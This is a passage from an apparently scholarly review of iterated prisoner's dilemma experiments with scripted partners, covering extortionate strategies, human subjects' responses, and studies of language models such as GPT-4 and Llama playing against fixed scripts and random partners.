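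Reputation did not explain all of the cooperation. Subjects in one group could not build reputations, yet their cooperation did not decline even after 200 single-shot rounds. Andreoni and Miller call this "homemade altruism", a tendency to cooperate that people bring to the laboratory. A tester who assumes that human subjects are selfish will therefore misread some of their moves.

### Scripts that extort

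TFT never earns more than its partner. Press and Dyson (2012), in *Iterated Prisoner’s Dilemma contains strategies that dominate any evolutionary opponent*, showed that an equally short rule can guarantee itself the larger share. One such script cooperates with probability 11/13 after CC, 1/2 after CD, 7/26 after DC and 0 after DD, where the script's own move comes first, as in the tables below. In a long game, this script's surplus (its average payoff minus P) is three times its partner's, however the partner plays.

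This is because the script's rate of cooperation cannot keep rising or falling forever, so its changes must average zero. After mutual cooperation (CC), for example, the script cooperates again with probability 11/13, so the expected change is 11/13 − 1 = −2/13, or −4/26.

| State | Script's surplus | Partner's surplus | Script's surplus − 3 × partner's | Chance of C next | Expected change in cooperation |
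|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CC | 2 | 2 | −4 | 11/13 | −4/26 |
| CD | −1 | 4 | −13 | 1/2 | −13/26 |
| DC | 4 | −1 | 7 | 7/26 | 7/26 |
| DD | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

In every state, the expected change equals the script's surplus minus three times the partner's, all divided by 26. The changes average zero over a long game, so the script's average surplus must be three times the partner's. Strategies that enforce a linear relation between the two players' payoffs are called zero-determinant strategies, after the matrix algebra in the original proof.

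Against a partner who always cooperates, the script cooperates in 7/11 of rounds and earns an average of 3.73 points a round, while the partner earns 1.91. Against a partner who always defects, both end up earning 1 point a round. The partner's best response is therefore to cooperate every time, and each extra point the partner earns by cooperating brings the script three more. A partner who resents the split can reduce the script's payoff only by lowering their own too. Press and Dyson concluded that a player who adapts toward higher payoffs will give in.

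The scheme depends on the extortioner holding out longer than the partner. People may find that hard, but a script never changes its rule.

### Extortionate and generous scripts against people

Hilbe, Röhl and Milinski (2014), in *Extortion subdues human players but is finally punished in the prisoner's dilemma*, tested whether people give in to extortion. Sixty first-year biology students in Kiel and Hamburg each played 60 rounds against one of four scripts. T, R, P and S were 50, 30, 10 and 0 cents, or ten cents for each of the usual points. The students knew only that the game would last many rounds.

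| Script | Students | Opens with | after CC | after CD | after DC | after DD |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Strong extortion | 16 | D | 0.692 | 0 | 0.538 | 0 |
| Mild extortion | 14 | D | 0.857 | 0 | 0.786 | 0 |
| Mild generosity | 14 | C | 1 | 0.077 | 1 | 0.154 |
| Strong generosity | 16 | C | 1 | 0.182 | 1 | 0.364 |

The strong extortioner enforces the same three-to-one split as the example above, with every expected change doubled, and the mild one enforces a split of 1.5 to one. The generous scripts measure payoffs from R instead of P. Whenever the pair falls short of mutual cooperation, the generous script takes the larger loss, which is three times the student's in the strong version and 1.5 times in the mild one.

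The design gave students a comparable incentive to cooperate with either type of script. The table compares the long-run averages implied by the scripts' rules with the scripts' actual earnings, in cents per round.

| Script | Student who always defects earns | Student who always cooperates earns | Script earns if the student always cooperates | Script earned in the experiment |
|---|---|---|---|---|
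| Strong extortion | 10.0 | 19.1 | 37.3 | 19.2 |
| Mild extortion | 10.0 | 25.4 | 33.1 | 20.8 |
| Mild generosity | 15.7 | 30.0 | 30.0 | 23.5 |
| Strong generosity | 22.3 | 30.0 | 30.0 | 23.7 |

The extortionate scripts earned more than their human partners. Students facing strong extortion earned about 12.8 cents a round, against the script's 19.2, and took home €17.65 on average, including a €10 show-up fee. Students facing strong generosity earned about 28 cents a round, against the script's 23.7, and took home €26.78. But the generous scripts earned over 18% more than the extortionate ones, because students cooperated with them in 67.7% of rounds and with the extortionate scripts in only 34.2%.

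The gap widened as the game went on. Cooperation with the generous scripts rose from 53% in the first ten rounds to 76% in the last ten. With the extortioners it rose from 30.3% to 39.7%, an increase that was not statistically significant. In the last ten rounds, a third of the students facing an extortioner never cooperated, compared with one student in 30 facing a generous script.

Hilbe and colleagues interpret students' reduced cooperation with extortionate scripts as costly punishment. Against the strong extortioner, a 10% cut in a student's cooperation reduced the script's payoff by 2.9 cents a round and the student's by 1.1 cents. More than half of the participants said afterwards that a concern for equality had affected their decisions.

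Another possible explanation, besides punishment, is that students did not learn in 60 rounds that cooperation would earn them more. Hilbe and his co-authors doubt this, because the generous scripts were just as complex and offered comparable incentives. However, the scripts differ in how a pair gets out of mutual defection. The extortioners open with D and never cooperate after DD, so the student has to cooperate first and earn nothing in that round, and the strong extortioner then cooperates only 54% of the time. The strong generous script cooperates after 36% of mutual defections, without waiting for the student. A student could easily give up on an extortioner without finding out what steady cooperation would have earned.

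Ordinary reciprocity could also produce much of the gap. Across all four groups, students cooperated 81.1% of the time after the partner had cooperated and 22.0% of the time otherwise. A player who followed these two rates against every script would, in the long run, cooperate in about 37% of rounds with the extortioners and 63% with the generous scripts, close to the actual 34.2% and 67.7%. The match is not an independent test, because the two rates come from the same data, but it does show that students could have behaved roughly as they did without noticing the unfair split or wanting to punish it.

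Studies also disagree on whether extortion always earns less than generosity. Wang, Zhou and colleagues (2016) reported that it can earn more, in *Extortion can outperform generosity in the iterated prisoner's dilemma*. When people play each other, the result depends on the incentives. D'Arcangelo, Andreozzi and Faillo (2021), in *Human players manage to extort more than the mutual cooperation payoff*, found that subjects tried to extort one another but succeeded only in games where extortion was part of a Nash equilibrium, a pair of strategies in which neither player can gain by switching alone. In the other games, the attempts only destroyed cooperation. In *Extortion strategies resist disciplining when higher competitiveness is rewarded with extra gain*, players who behaved like extortioners earned less from the game than generous players, and earned more overall only when the experimenters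 added a €10 bonus.

### Telling subjects that the partner is a program

Hilbe and his co-authors did not tell students whether they would play a computer or each other. Six volunteers at a time sat behind opaque partitions and played under pseudonyms, so many of them probably assumed that their partner was someone else in the room. The instructions contained no false statements, but they did not correct this mistaken belief.

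Experimental economists usually apply a stricter rule. March's review covers 90 studies and excludes any that deceived subjects, which for March includes not telling them that they are playing a program. Two of the 90 do not meet this standard, in one treatment or throughout. In one of these, Eyal Winter and Shmuel Zamir concealed the programs in the main treatment of a bargaining game, then revealed them in a second treatment and found little difference.

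March concludes that people generally play more selfishly, and closer to what theory predicts for a rational player, when they know they face computers. In public goods games, where each member of a group decides how much to pay into a common pot, contributions are around 50% lower with computer partners. Mike Farjam and Oliver Kirchkamp found smaller price bubbles in an experimental asset market when traders thought programs might be present, although every trader was human.

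*Algorithm exploitation* (Karpus, Krüger and colleagues, 2021) cites experiments with repeated games in which people cooperated with learning algorithms while they thought they were playing another person, but cooperation collapsed when they knew they were playing a machine.

Telling subjects the script's full rule also causes problems. March points out that subjects may take the rule for the right way to play and copy it. A subject who plays TFT after reading a description of it might be reciprocating or following what looked like advice. Subjects who know the rule don't always play a best response, either. In *Facing the Grim Truth*, people played robots that followed GRIM, and some cooperated after they had defected, which can only lose points. Others cooperated for a while and then defected, perhaps hoping to catch the last round.

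Results from experiments that disclose the scripted partner can't substitute for results from those that don't. Disclosure determines whether an experiment measures how people treat a program or how they treat a partner they believe is human.

Karpus and his colleagues directly compared how people treat human and AI partners in games played once, so that fear of retaliation played no part. The AI partners copied choices that people had made in the same games. In the prisoner's dilemma, 49% of participants cooperated with a human and 36% with the AI. In a trust game, the first player could take a risk by cooperating, and the second could then either share the gain, for 70 points each, or take 100 and leave the first player with nothing. As second players, 75% of participants shared with a human and 34% with an AI.

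People defected more on the AI than on humans when they stood to gain from it, and in a further game they reported less guilt about having done so. Mistrust does not explain this, because 79% of the second players in the trust game had expected a human to cooperate and 83% had expected the AI to. A wish to beat the machine does not explain it either. People cooperated about equally with humans and the AI in a game where defecting on a cooperator puts a player ahead of the partner but lowers the player's own score. A later study, *Human cooperation with artificial agents varies across countries*, found that this difference in how people treat humans and AI does not appear in every culture.

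### Whether defecting on a program wrongs anyone

Testers use "exploitation" to describe the payoff gained by defecting on a cooperator. In ordinary speech, the word also implies taking unfair advantage of somebody, and a script may not be somebody who can be treated unfairly. With Hilbe and colleagues' payoffs, each defection against ALLC, a script that always cooperates, gains the subject 20 cents and lowers the script's score by 30. If nobody receives the script's earnings, a subject who knows the facts and defects every time has arguably played well and harmed nobody.

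The experimenter keeps whatever the program earns and so bears the loss when a subject defects, but March notes that research has largely ignored altruism toward the experimenter. When Takafumi Yamakawa and Yoshitaka Okano had some subjects receive a computer's earnings in a public goods game, contributions rose. That suggests some people hold back from defecting when another subject would bear the loss, and with most scripts no other subject does.

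The fact that no one benefits from a machine's earnings cannot fully explain how people treat machines. Karpus and colleagues repeated the trust game with an AI that earned money for the institution it represented, and people were just as ready to exploit it. They acknowledge that this is a weak test, because causing an organisation to lose money is different from causing a particular person to lose it.

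The subject's beliefs about the partner also matter morally. A student who thinks the partner is a classmate and defects while that partner keeps cooperating is willing to take money from a classmate, even if the partner is a program and nobody is harmed. The same moves are much weaker evidence about someone who knows that the partner is a program.

Some philosophers think an artificial partner could itself be a victim. *The exploitation argument against artificial companionship* argues that people could wrong a robot carer that befriends them, and not merely show a bad attitude toward it. This argument concerns machines that form relationships, so it is hard to extend to a script as simple as ALLC.

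Karpus et al. worry that people who cannot tell whether a partner is human may start to exploit humans too, though their experiments do not test this. If it happened, defecting on programs could harm people indirectly, but a subject's score against ALLC would not measure that harm. The score supports a moral judgement of the subject only if the subject believed that defecting would leave somebody worse off. A report of the score should therefore state what the subject knew about the partner and who received the partner's earnings.

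## GPT-4 and the partner that defects once

Researchers began using language models as subjects in these games in 2023. That May, the preprint *Playing repeated games with Large Language Models* described repeated games in which OpenAI's GPT-3, GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 played one another and simple scripts. Akata, Schulz and colleagues (2025) published the journal version in *Nature Human Behaviour*, which reported on five models and added an experiment with people.

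The five models were GPT-4, two older OpenAI models (text-davinci-002 and text-davinci-003), Anthropic's Claude 2 and the 70-billion-parameter version of Meta's Llama 2. Newer models have replaced all of them, so their scores are out of date. The study still matters for its method and for its best-known result, "GPT-4 is unforgiving." Affonso's study of 25 models, covered in a later section, gives a more recent picture of forgiveness.

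### The set-up

The researchers told the model at the start that each game would last ten rounds. They listed the payoffs in plain sentences and called the two moves F and J, so that words like "cooperate" would not influence the model. After each round they added both players' choices and points to the prompt and asked for the next move.

The payoffs were T = 10, R = 8, P = 5 and S = 0. The models had to answer with a single token, in effect one letter, so they could not write out any reasoning before they moved. The researchers set the temperature to 0, which makes a model give its most probable answer every time.

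The models first played one another in 1,224 games drawn from every type of two-player game in which each player chooses between two moves. Akata and colleagues divided each model's points by the most it could have earned if both players had moved entirely in its favour. GPT-4 had the highest score overall, 0.854, and the highest in the prisoner's dilemma family, 0.871. In the prisoner's dilemma, exploiting a partner can score higher on this measure than cooperating. With the payoffs above, ten rounds of mutual cooperation score 0.8, while defecting ten times on a partner that never retaliates scores 1.

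To study the prisoner's dilemma more closely, the researchers added three scripts: ALLC, ALLD and one that defects in round one and cooperates in the other nine. The defect-once script was meant to test whether a model would resume cooperating with a partner that had betrayed it once. The script's moves don't depend on the model's, so the best response is to defect in every round, which earns 95 points.

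### What the models did

The table shows how many times each model defected in ten rounds, with its points in brackets. The last three rows are calculated from the rules of familiar strategies.

| Player | Against ALLC | Against ALLD | Against defect-once |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | 0 (80) | 9 (45) | 9 (90) |
| Claude 2 | 9 (98) | 8 (40) | 8 (88) |
| text-davinci-003 | 9 (98) | 4 (20) | 1 (74) |
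| text-davinci-002 | 0 (80) | 0 (0) | 0 (72) |
| Llama 2 | 0 (80) | 0 (0) | 0 (72) |
| TFT | 0 (80) | 9 (45) | 1 (74) |
| GRIM | 0 (80) | 9 (45) | 9 (90) |
| Win-stay-lose-shift | 0 (80) | 5 (25) | 9 (90) |

Against the defect-once script, GPT-4 cooperated in round one and its partner defected. GPT-4 then defected in the next nine rounds, while its partner cooperated in all of them. All three of GPT-4's results match GRIM's.

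All three scripts are needed to establish the match. ALLC rules out a model that always defects. ALLD rules out win-stay-lose-shift, which would have gone back to cooperating every second round. The defect-once script rules out TFT, which would have cooperated again in round three.

GPT-4 did not follow GRIM against every partner, however. In its game with Claude 2, it cooperated three times, defected seven times and scored 43. Seven defections earn at least 35 points, and the remaining 8 can only have come from one round of mutual cooperation, so Claude 2 must have defected in the other two rounds in which GPT-4 cooperated. By the second of those rounds Claude 2 had already defected on GPT-4, and a GRIM player would no longer have cooperated.

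Text-davinci-002 and Llama 2 never defected against any of the eight players in the study. They cooperated throughout with the defect-once script, and they also cooperated ten times with ALLD, earning nothing. Their records show no sign that they were responding to their partners at all, so their cooperation after the script's defection is not good evidence of forgiveness. The researchers had already dropped several smaller models, including Falcon and smaller versions of Llama 2, because they picked the option listed first in the prompt more than 95% of the time.

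Summed over all eight partners, GPT-4 earned 581 points, behind ALLD with 640 and Claude 2 with 631. It fell behind Claude 2 mainly because Claude 2 defected against partners that always cooperated and GPT-4 did not. Akata and colleagues report that GPT-4 generally played better than all the other agents in these games, but their statistical test probably compared it with the other agents taken together, which averaged 490.

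### Whether "unforgiving" is the right word

Akata and colleagues describe GPT-4 as "particularly unforgiving and selfish", but they also acknowledge that constant defection is the equilibrium of a prisoner's dilemma with a known last round. The defect-once script is a flawed test of forgiveness because forgiving it loses points. Suspicious TFT also opens with a defection, but it rewards a subject that forgives. The table compares the two scripts over ten rounds with the study's payoffs. The suspicious TFT column is a calculation, as the study did not include that script.

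| Subject's plan | Points against defect-once | Points against suspicious TFT |
|---|---|---|
| Always D | 95 | 50 |
| C in round one, then always D | 90 | 50 |
| TFT | 74 | 50 |
| C for nine rounds, then D | 74 | 74 |
| Always C | 72 | 72 |

Against the defect-once script, GPT-4's play earned 16 points more than TFT would have and 18 more than steady cooperation. From round two on, a subject that cares only about points would make the same moves against this script as one that holds a grudge. Against suspicious TFT, the same play earns 50 points, 22 fewer than steady cooperation. TFT does no better than GRIM there, because it and suspicious TFT take turns defecting.

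If the subject opens with C, both scripts play D and then C, so it cannot tell them apart at first. They differ in round three only if the subject defects in round two, which makes that defection a sensible test. A subject that defects in round two, cooperates in round three, and then plays the best response to whichever script it has found earns 88 against the defect-once script and 68 against suspicious TFT. Cooperating until the last round earns 74 against either. If these are the only two possibilities, the test is worthwhile when the subject puts the chance of the defect-once script above 30%.

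GPT-4's moves against the defect-once script are consistent with a subject that tested its partner and found defection safe. Its games against ALLC are harder to explain that way, because it cooperated in all ten rounds and earned 80 of a possible 100 points. A subject that wants points might cooperate in the early rounds in case its partner is GRIM, but no partner can retaliate after round ten, and GPT-4 still gave up the extra 2 points it could have earned by defecting then. In further experiments, Akata and colleagues found that GPT-4 did not change its play in the last round, or when they varied the chance of the game continuing.

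Most of this behavior fits a player that defects after a betrayal and otherwise cooperates, with little regard for the payoffs. "Unforgiving" describes such a player reasonably well, though supporting that label requires comparing the defect-once game with the ALLC game. "Selfish" doesn't fit, since GPT-4 never exploited a partner that had not defected first in its games against scripts.

Akata and colleagues also write that a rational player who knows the number of rounds would always prefer to defect. That is wrong against TFT with their payoffs too, since constant defection earns 55 points and defecting only in the last round earns 82.

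### Rewording the prompt and adding a hint

The models gave their most probable answer every time, so repeating the same game would have added little. The researchers varied the wording instead. They shuffled the order of the options, replaced F and J with other letters, and expressed payoffs as points, dollars or coins. They also tried two cover stories, stated goals, longer games and outcomes described in words.

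GPT-4 seldom returned to cooperation with the defect-once script in any version. Both players cooperated in at most one round in ten for every combination of letters and units except two that used coins. Akata and colleagues conclude that no particular feature of the prompt was responsible. The two exceptions suggest that the unit of payment can matter even when the numbers stay the same.

Two further changes gave GPT-4 more information about its partner, with opposite results.

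To learn whether GPT-4 had failed to understand that its partner wanted to cooperate again, the researchers ran a version in which they told it that the other player would defect once and otherwise cooperate. GPT-4 then defected in all ten rounds, which is the best response. This shows that GPT-4 could use a description of the script to its advantage, but it leaves open what GPT-4 had worked out for itself in the original game, where nobody described the script.

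In the other version, GPT-4 was told that the other player sometimes makes mistakes, and it began to cooperate again. The idea came from an experiment by Drew Fudenberg, David Rand and Anna Dreber, published in 2012, in which people forgave more readily when they knew a partner's defection could be an error. This script would have cooperated either way, so GPT-4 earned 8 points instead of 10 in each round in which it cooperated again.

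The hint made GPT-4 more forgiving and lowered its score. It was also false for this script, which defects in round one by rule. A subject that believed the hint would still have good reason to cooperate, because a partner that defected by accident may well reciprocate, like suspicious TFT after its opening move. GPT-4 may have revised its view of the partner in this way, or it may have taken the mention of mistakes as a suggestion to be lenient. Either would produce the same moves. Giving the hint in a game against ALLD could separate the two explanations, because a subject that weighs the evidence should soon stop believing that every defection is an accident.

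### A partner that takes turns

The second game the researchers studied closely was the Battle of the Sexes. A couple want to spend the evening together, but one prefers football and the other ballet. If both choose football, the player who prefers it earns 10 and the other earns 7. If both choose ballet, the payoffs are reversed, and if they choose differently, neither earns anything. People who play this game repeatedly often take turns, so the researchers wrote a script that alternates between the two options, starting with the one the other player prefers.

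GPT-4, playing as the football fan, chose football in every round. It matched the script in five rounds out of ten and earned 50 points, while the script earned 35. If GPT-4 had alternated too, both would have earned 85. In the prisoner's dilemma, GPT-4's persistence raised its score against the defect-once script, but here similar persistence lowered both players' scores.

Rewording the prompt did not help. When the researchers gradually changed the payoffs until GPT-4 preferred the other option, it switched to choosing that one every time. But GPT-4 could sometimes give way, choosing ballet in six of the ten rounds against a script that always chose ballet.

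Akata and colleagues then tested whether GPT-4 had missed the pattern. When they asked it, as a player in the game, to predict the script's next move, it predicted the alternation correctly from round five onwards. When they showed it the same game as an outside observer, it predicted correctly from round three. GPT-4 could therefore predict the script's moves in the last six rounds, yet in three of them it chose football when the script chose ballet, and earned nothing.

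A simpler explanation than bargaining is that GPT-4 had to answer with one letter, so nothing in the procedure led it to predict the partner's choice before making its own. People do hold out for their preferred option in the hope that a partner will give in, but that cannot explain GPT-4's choice in round ten, when the script chose ballet and no later round remained in which a concession could pay off.

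Akata and colleagues tested something close to this with a method they call social chain-of-thought prompting, in which GPT-4 predicts its partner's move before choosing its own. With this prompt, GPT-4 matched the alternating script in eight rounds and chose football in seven. A player who chooses football for the first five rounds and then takes turns would have the same record and earn 71 points. The researchers say GPT-4 began taking turns in round five, which also fits, because taking turns meant choosing football in that round.

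This experiment is useful to testers because it includes a separate question about the partner's next move. A subject could score 50 against the alternating script because it never noticed the pattern or because it noticed and did nothing about it, and the moves alone do not distinguish the two. Researchers have since measured a reasoning model's beliefs about its scripted opponent in more detail, as a later section describes.

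### People playing GPT-4

Games against simple scripts had shown GPT-4's habits, and the researchers wanted to know whether changing one of them would matter to a partner who could adapt. They recruited 195 people online to play ten rounds of the prisoner's dilemma and ten of the Battle of the Sexes. Some played ordinary GPT-4 in both games, and the others played the version that predicted its partner's move before choosing its own. The researchers told participants that an opponent might be a person or an artificial agent, although the researchers knew it was always GPT-4, and they explained this afterwards. Hilbe and his co-authors had told their students less about their opponents.

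In the Battle of the Sexes, people who played against the predict-first version of GPT-4 earned about 0.74 points more per round than people who played against ordinary GPT-4, and they chose the same option as their partner more often. The improvement the researchers had found against a fixed alternating script therefore carried over to people, who can change their play.

The prisoner's dilemma results were weaker. Both players cooperated slightly more often with the predict-first version, but people's scores rose by only an estimated 0.10 points a round, with a 95% confidence interval from −0.31 to 0.51, so a modest effect in either direction is still possible. People were also more likely to believe that the predict-first version was human. Karpus and his colleagues found that people cooperate less with an AI than with a person, so this belief might account for some of the extra cooperation.

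The researchers did not try the hint about mistakes in games with people. They chose predict-first prompting because it had changed GPT-4's play more reliably. The study therefore does not show whether a more forgiving GPT-4 would have done better with human partners, who make real mistakes and can return a favour, though forgiveness has most to offer in that setting.

### Other tests of the same kind

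*GPT in Game Theory Experiments* (2023), a concurrent study by other researchers, had GPT-4 play five-round prisoner's dilemmas under prompts that made it either "fair" or "selfish". Under both prompts, GPT-4 seldom went back to cooperating after a round of mutual defection, and the paper notes that this agrees with the Akata preprint. The agreement is loose, however, because after mutual defection the partner has not yet returned to cooperating, whereas the defect-once partner cooperated nine times after its defection.

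*The Machine Psychology of Cooperation* (2023) used unconditional scripts and two versions of TFT, labelled T4TC and T4TD, which apparently open with C and D respectively. If so, T4TD is suspicious TFT, the partner with which forgiveness raises a player's score. Models prompted to be cooperative cooperated more with T4TC than with T4TD. But they cooperated about as much with constant defectors as with T4TD, although the researchers had expected them to distinguish the two. These models' leniency was poorly matched to whether the partner would reciprocate.

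Scripted opponents are now routine in such work. *The Butterfly Effect in LLM Social Simulations* (2026) tests GPT-5.2 and three other recent models over ten rounds against TFT, RANDOM, ALLC and ALLD, and cites Akata and colleagues first among the earlier studies it follows. It does not use the defect-once script, and of the four scripts it does use, only RANDOM can separate a subject that plays TFT from one that plays GRIM. The study also records a defection whenever a model's answer is still unreadable after one retry. If a cooperative model twice failed to give a readable answer in the same round, TFT would retaliate, and the record would show that the model had defected first.

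## Three language models against random partners

Fontana and colleagues had language models play RANDOM and varied its chance of cooperating, p, in steps of 0.1, from always defecting (ALLD) at p = 0 to always cooperating (ALLC) at p = 1. The resulting curve for each model shows how cooperative a partner has to be before the model cooperates too. Later tests often use only one value of p. Affonso and *Tracking Representations in LLM Reasoning Traces for Iterated Games* (2026) both fixed it at one half.

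The study tested the 70-billion-parameter versions of Meta's Llama 2 and Llama 3, and OpenAI's GPT-3.5. Newer models have since replaced all three. Each model played 100 games of 100 rounds at every value of p, with the usual points. The researchers told the models the number of rounds and called the moves "Cooperate" and "Defect", whereas Akata and colleagues had used neutral letters. The models had to give their move before their reason, so they could not work out their reasons before choosing.

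### Checking that the models understood the game

Almost any series of moves could be a strategy, so researchers cannot tell from the moves alone whether a model has misread the payoffs. Fontana and colleagues therefore questioned the models in every round of three separate 100-round games. They asked about the rules, such as the lowest payoff a player can get in one round, about the history, such as what a player did in round five, and about the current totals.

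The models answered most questions correctly 80 to 100% of the time. An earlier prompt left out the totals, and Llama 2 did badly when it had to count moves and add up points itself. Once the researchers supplied the totals, its answers were nearly perfect. They tuned the prompt only on Llama 2, but it also worked for the other two models. Telling Llama 2 to think step by step did not make its answers more accurate.

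These checks make it less likely that a model defected because it had the payoffs backwards, but they do not test what the model inferred about its partner. A model could recall every past move correctly and still not notice that its partner's moves did not depend on its own. Akata and colleagues came closer to testing this when they asked GPT-4 to predict the script's next move.

### Why the models saw only ten rounds

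The researchers also used games against ALLD, which always defects, to decide how much of the game's history to put in the prompt. They assumed that a model should defect once it recognises this.

Against a partner that never cooperated, Llama 2 began defecting steadily after about five to ten rounds, whether it saw the whole history or only the last ten rounds. It kept defecting when it saw only ten rounds, but with the whole history it gradually returned to cooperating, and did so every time after round 50. The length of the history made no difference to Llama 3 or GPT-3.5. GPT-3.5 was slower to start defecting and still cooperated about 20% of the time. In the main experiment, the researchers showed all three models the last ten rounds.

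They suggest that Llama 2 drifted back to cooperating because it prefers positive words and makes poor use of long prompts. The word "cooperate" probably doesn't explain all of this, because Llama 2 also cooperated throughout with ALLD in Akata and colleagues' games, where the moves were called F and J.

The researchers picked a history length at which Llama 2 defects against ALLD, so its low cooperation at p = 0 is not independent evidence that it is cautious. With the full history, it would have looked like an unconditional cooperator in the second half of that game.

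Ten rounds also give little information about a random partner's cooperation rate. A partner with p = 0.5 cooperates seven or more times in 17% of ten-round stretches, and one with p = 0.7 cooperates five times or fewer in 15% of them. The totals in the prompt may not have helped, because in the example Fontana and colleagues print, they cover only the visible rounds.

### The cooperation curves

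Llama 2 hardly ever cooperated when p was 0.4 or lower. Above that, its cooperation rose quickly, most steeply between p = 0.6 and 0.7. GPT-3.5 cooperated in 20 to 40% of rounds when p was below 0.5, and did not reach full cooperation even with a partner that always cooperated. Llama 3 cooperated in fewer than 30% of rounds whenever p was below 1, and in nearly all rounds when p was 1.

Fontana and colleagues take the general rise in cooperation as a sign of at least minimal strategic behavior. In terms of points, it is the opposite of strategic, because each cooperative move against RANDOM earns 1 + p fewer points than defecting would.

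A player that cooperated whenever its partner had cooperated in at least seven of the ten visible rounds would produce a curve much like Llama 2's. After the opening rounds, it would cooperate 5% of the time at p = 0.4, 38% at 0.6, 65% at 0.7 and 99% at 0.9, and its curve would be steepest at about 0.67. The study did not test this rule, and other rules might fit as well. If Llama 2 was doing something similar, the shape of its curve depended partly on the number of visible rounds.

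A middling average can also hide a mixture of mostly cooperative and mostly hostile games. *Interpretable Risk Mitigation in LLM Agent Systems* (2025) ran a similar test on Mixtral, an open-weight model, and also found an S-shaped curve. Against partners that defected less than 30% of the time, Mixtral's play varied widely from game to game and depended on the partner's first few moves. If those were defections, the model did not easily go back to cooperating.

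The two studies disagree about the effect of temperature, the setting that controls how random a model's answers are. In one, raising it from 0 to 0.1 could move Mixtral's defection rate from 0.1 to 0.9. Fontana and colleagues compared temperatures of 0.1, 0.7 and 1.0 for Llama 3 and GPT-3.5 and found very similar curves, though GPT-3.5's became more S-shaped at 0.1. They did not test 0, and they could not include Llama 2 because the service they used had withdrawn it.

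### Strategy estimates and behavioral scores

Fontana and colleagues also compared each model's moves with those of known strategies, using their variant of strategy frequency estimation. Llama 3 was closest to GRIM at every value of p. Llama 2 and GPT-3.5 were closest to GRIM against less cooperative partners and to ALLC once p passed about 0.6.

Against most random partners, GRIM and ALLD play almost identically. At p = 0.5, for example, GRIM cooperates in only two rounds out of 100 on average. The estimate of GRIM instead of ALLD therefore depends on only a couple of opening moves, which show that the models usually began by cooperating.

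The evidence for the apparent switch from GRIM to ALLC has a similar weakness. None of the candidate strategies counts the partner's moves over several rounds, so a player with the seven-in-ten rule might look like GRIM against hostile partners and like ALLC against friendly ones without changing its rule. *Constructing strategies in the indefinitely repeated prisoner's dilemma game* (2018), a study of human play by Julian Romero and Yaroslav Rosokha, warns that this kind of estimation can miss features that depend on more than the previous round.

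The behavioral scores follow the same pattern. All three models scored high on being nice, meaning they were rarely the first to defect. Niceness is an easy test when p is low, since the partner usually defects in round one. A subject that cooperated once and then always defected would count as nice in 90% of games at p = 0.1 and in 10% at p = 0.9. At p = 1, where one defection in 100 rounds is enough to fail, each model still passed in about half of its games or more.

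Against hostile partners, the models retaliated often and seldom returned to cooperation. Above p = 0.5, Llama 2 and GPT-3.5 became more forgiving, while Llama 3 forgave little at any value of p below 1. No model was simultaneously nice, forgiving and retaliatory at any value of p. Fontana and colleagues point out that successful strategies such as TFT combine all three.

How much this matters depends on when a defection counts as forgiven, which the paper's formula does not specify. If the subject must cooperate in the next round, it cannot both forgive an unprovoked defection and retaliate against it, so TFT would fail too. If the subject may retaliate first and then return to cooperation, TFT passes. The paper does not plot TFT's scores, which would have settled the question.

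The larger difficulty is that a random partner never rewards forgiveness. TFT does well in tournaments because many of its opponents respond to its moves, but these partners don't. The table gives the expected points over 100 rounds, calculated from the scripts' rules.

| Partner's p | Rounds in which GRIM cooperates | Always D | GRIM | TFT | Always C |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 100 | 99 | 99 | 0 |
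| 0.5 | 2 | 300 | 297 | 224 | 150 |
| 0.7 | 3 | 380 | 374 | 260 | 210 |
| 0.9 | 10 | 460 | 441 | 289 | 270 |
| 1 | 100 | 500 | 300 | 300 | 300 |

The models did not know that their partners were random, so some cooperation was reasonable. An unprovoked defection rules out a partner that plays tit for tat exactly, but not one that plays it with occasional slips, and forgiving that partner can be worthwhile. The scores depend on both a model's willingness to forgive and its estimate of how likely the partner is to respond. Thinking harder about a random partner's intentions does not help, and Payne and Alloui-Cros call one OpenAI model's attempts to do so "futile".

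### Whether Llama 3 was exploitative

Fontana and colleagues describe Llama 3's behavior as "consistently uncooperative and exploitative" unless the partner always cooperates. That exception matters because ALLC is the clearest test of exploitation. Llama 3 cooperated with ALLC almost every time and earned about 300 points, when constant defection would have earned 500. It earned more than 400 against the partner with p = 0.9.

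A GRIM player would produce this pattern. It would cooperate in 10% of rounds at p = 0.9 and in all of them at p = 1, and it would never be the first to defect. It would also get a high troublemaking score, because at p = 0.9 it defects in about 90% of the rounds that follow a cooperative move.

The ten-round window complicates this reading. At p = 0.9, about 35% of ten-round stretches contain no defection by the partner. A player that cooperated whenever it could see no defection would have cooperated in about 38% of all rounds. Llama 3 cooperated in fewer than 30%, so it must sometimes have defected when it could see no defection by its partner. If the totals covered only those ten rounds, as in the printed example, nothing in the prompt at those times showed that the partner had ever defected.

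Llama 3 therefore seldom started defecting against a cooperator, but often kept defecting once it had started. It may have been continuing the pattern of its own moves in the log, or responding to the 5 points a round that defecting earned. The defect-once script would help test these explanations. From round 12 on, a ten-round window would contain only cooperation from that partner, and a tester could then rerun the same rounds with the model's own past defections replaced by cooperation.

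At least one later model has exploited its partner more directly. *Tracking Representations in LLM Reasoning Traces for Iterated Games* presents a game against ALLC in which a reasoning model became much more likely to defect once it had identified its partner as an unconditional cooperator. A later section covers that study.

### The comparison with people

Fontana and colleagues conclude that the models were at least as cooperative as the typical human player. Their human data came from earlier experiments, not from games they ran themselves.

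In *The Evolution of Cooperation in Infinitely Repeated Games* (Dal Bó and Fréchette, 2011), 266 students played one another for money. Each match ended at random, after an average of 1.96 or 4.42 rounds depending on the continuation probability. The students cooperated in 9.8% to 76.4% of rounds, depending on that probability and on the reward for mutual cooperation, so the study gives no single typical human rate to compare a model with. In the harshest condition, the estimated share of always defect (ALLD) was 92%. In the most favorable one, it was zero, and tit for tat (TFT) had the largest share, at 56%.

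"Hostile" conditions also differed between the students and the models. The students faced short games and a small reward for cooperating, whereas the models faced partners that defected often, with payoffs and game length held fixed. Fontana and colleagues are therefore comparing responses to different problems when they contrast people who play ALLD in unfavorable conditions with models that play GRIM.

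Most importantly, the students' partners could reward cooperation by cooperating in return, while the models' partners could not. Students were also more likely to open with C if their previous partner had done so. They had between 23 and 77 matches in which to learn, and the strategy estimates come from late in the sessions, whereas each of the models' games started afresh. Even if a model and a student cooperated equally often, the student might have been trying to earn later cooperation while the model was losing points.

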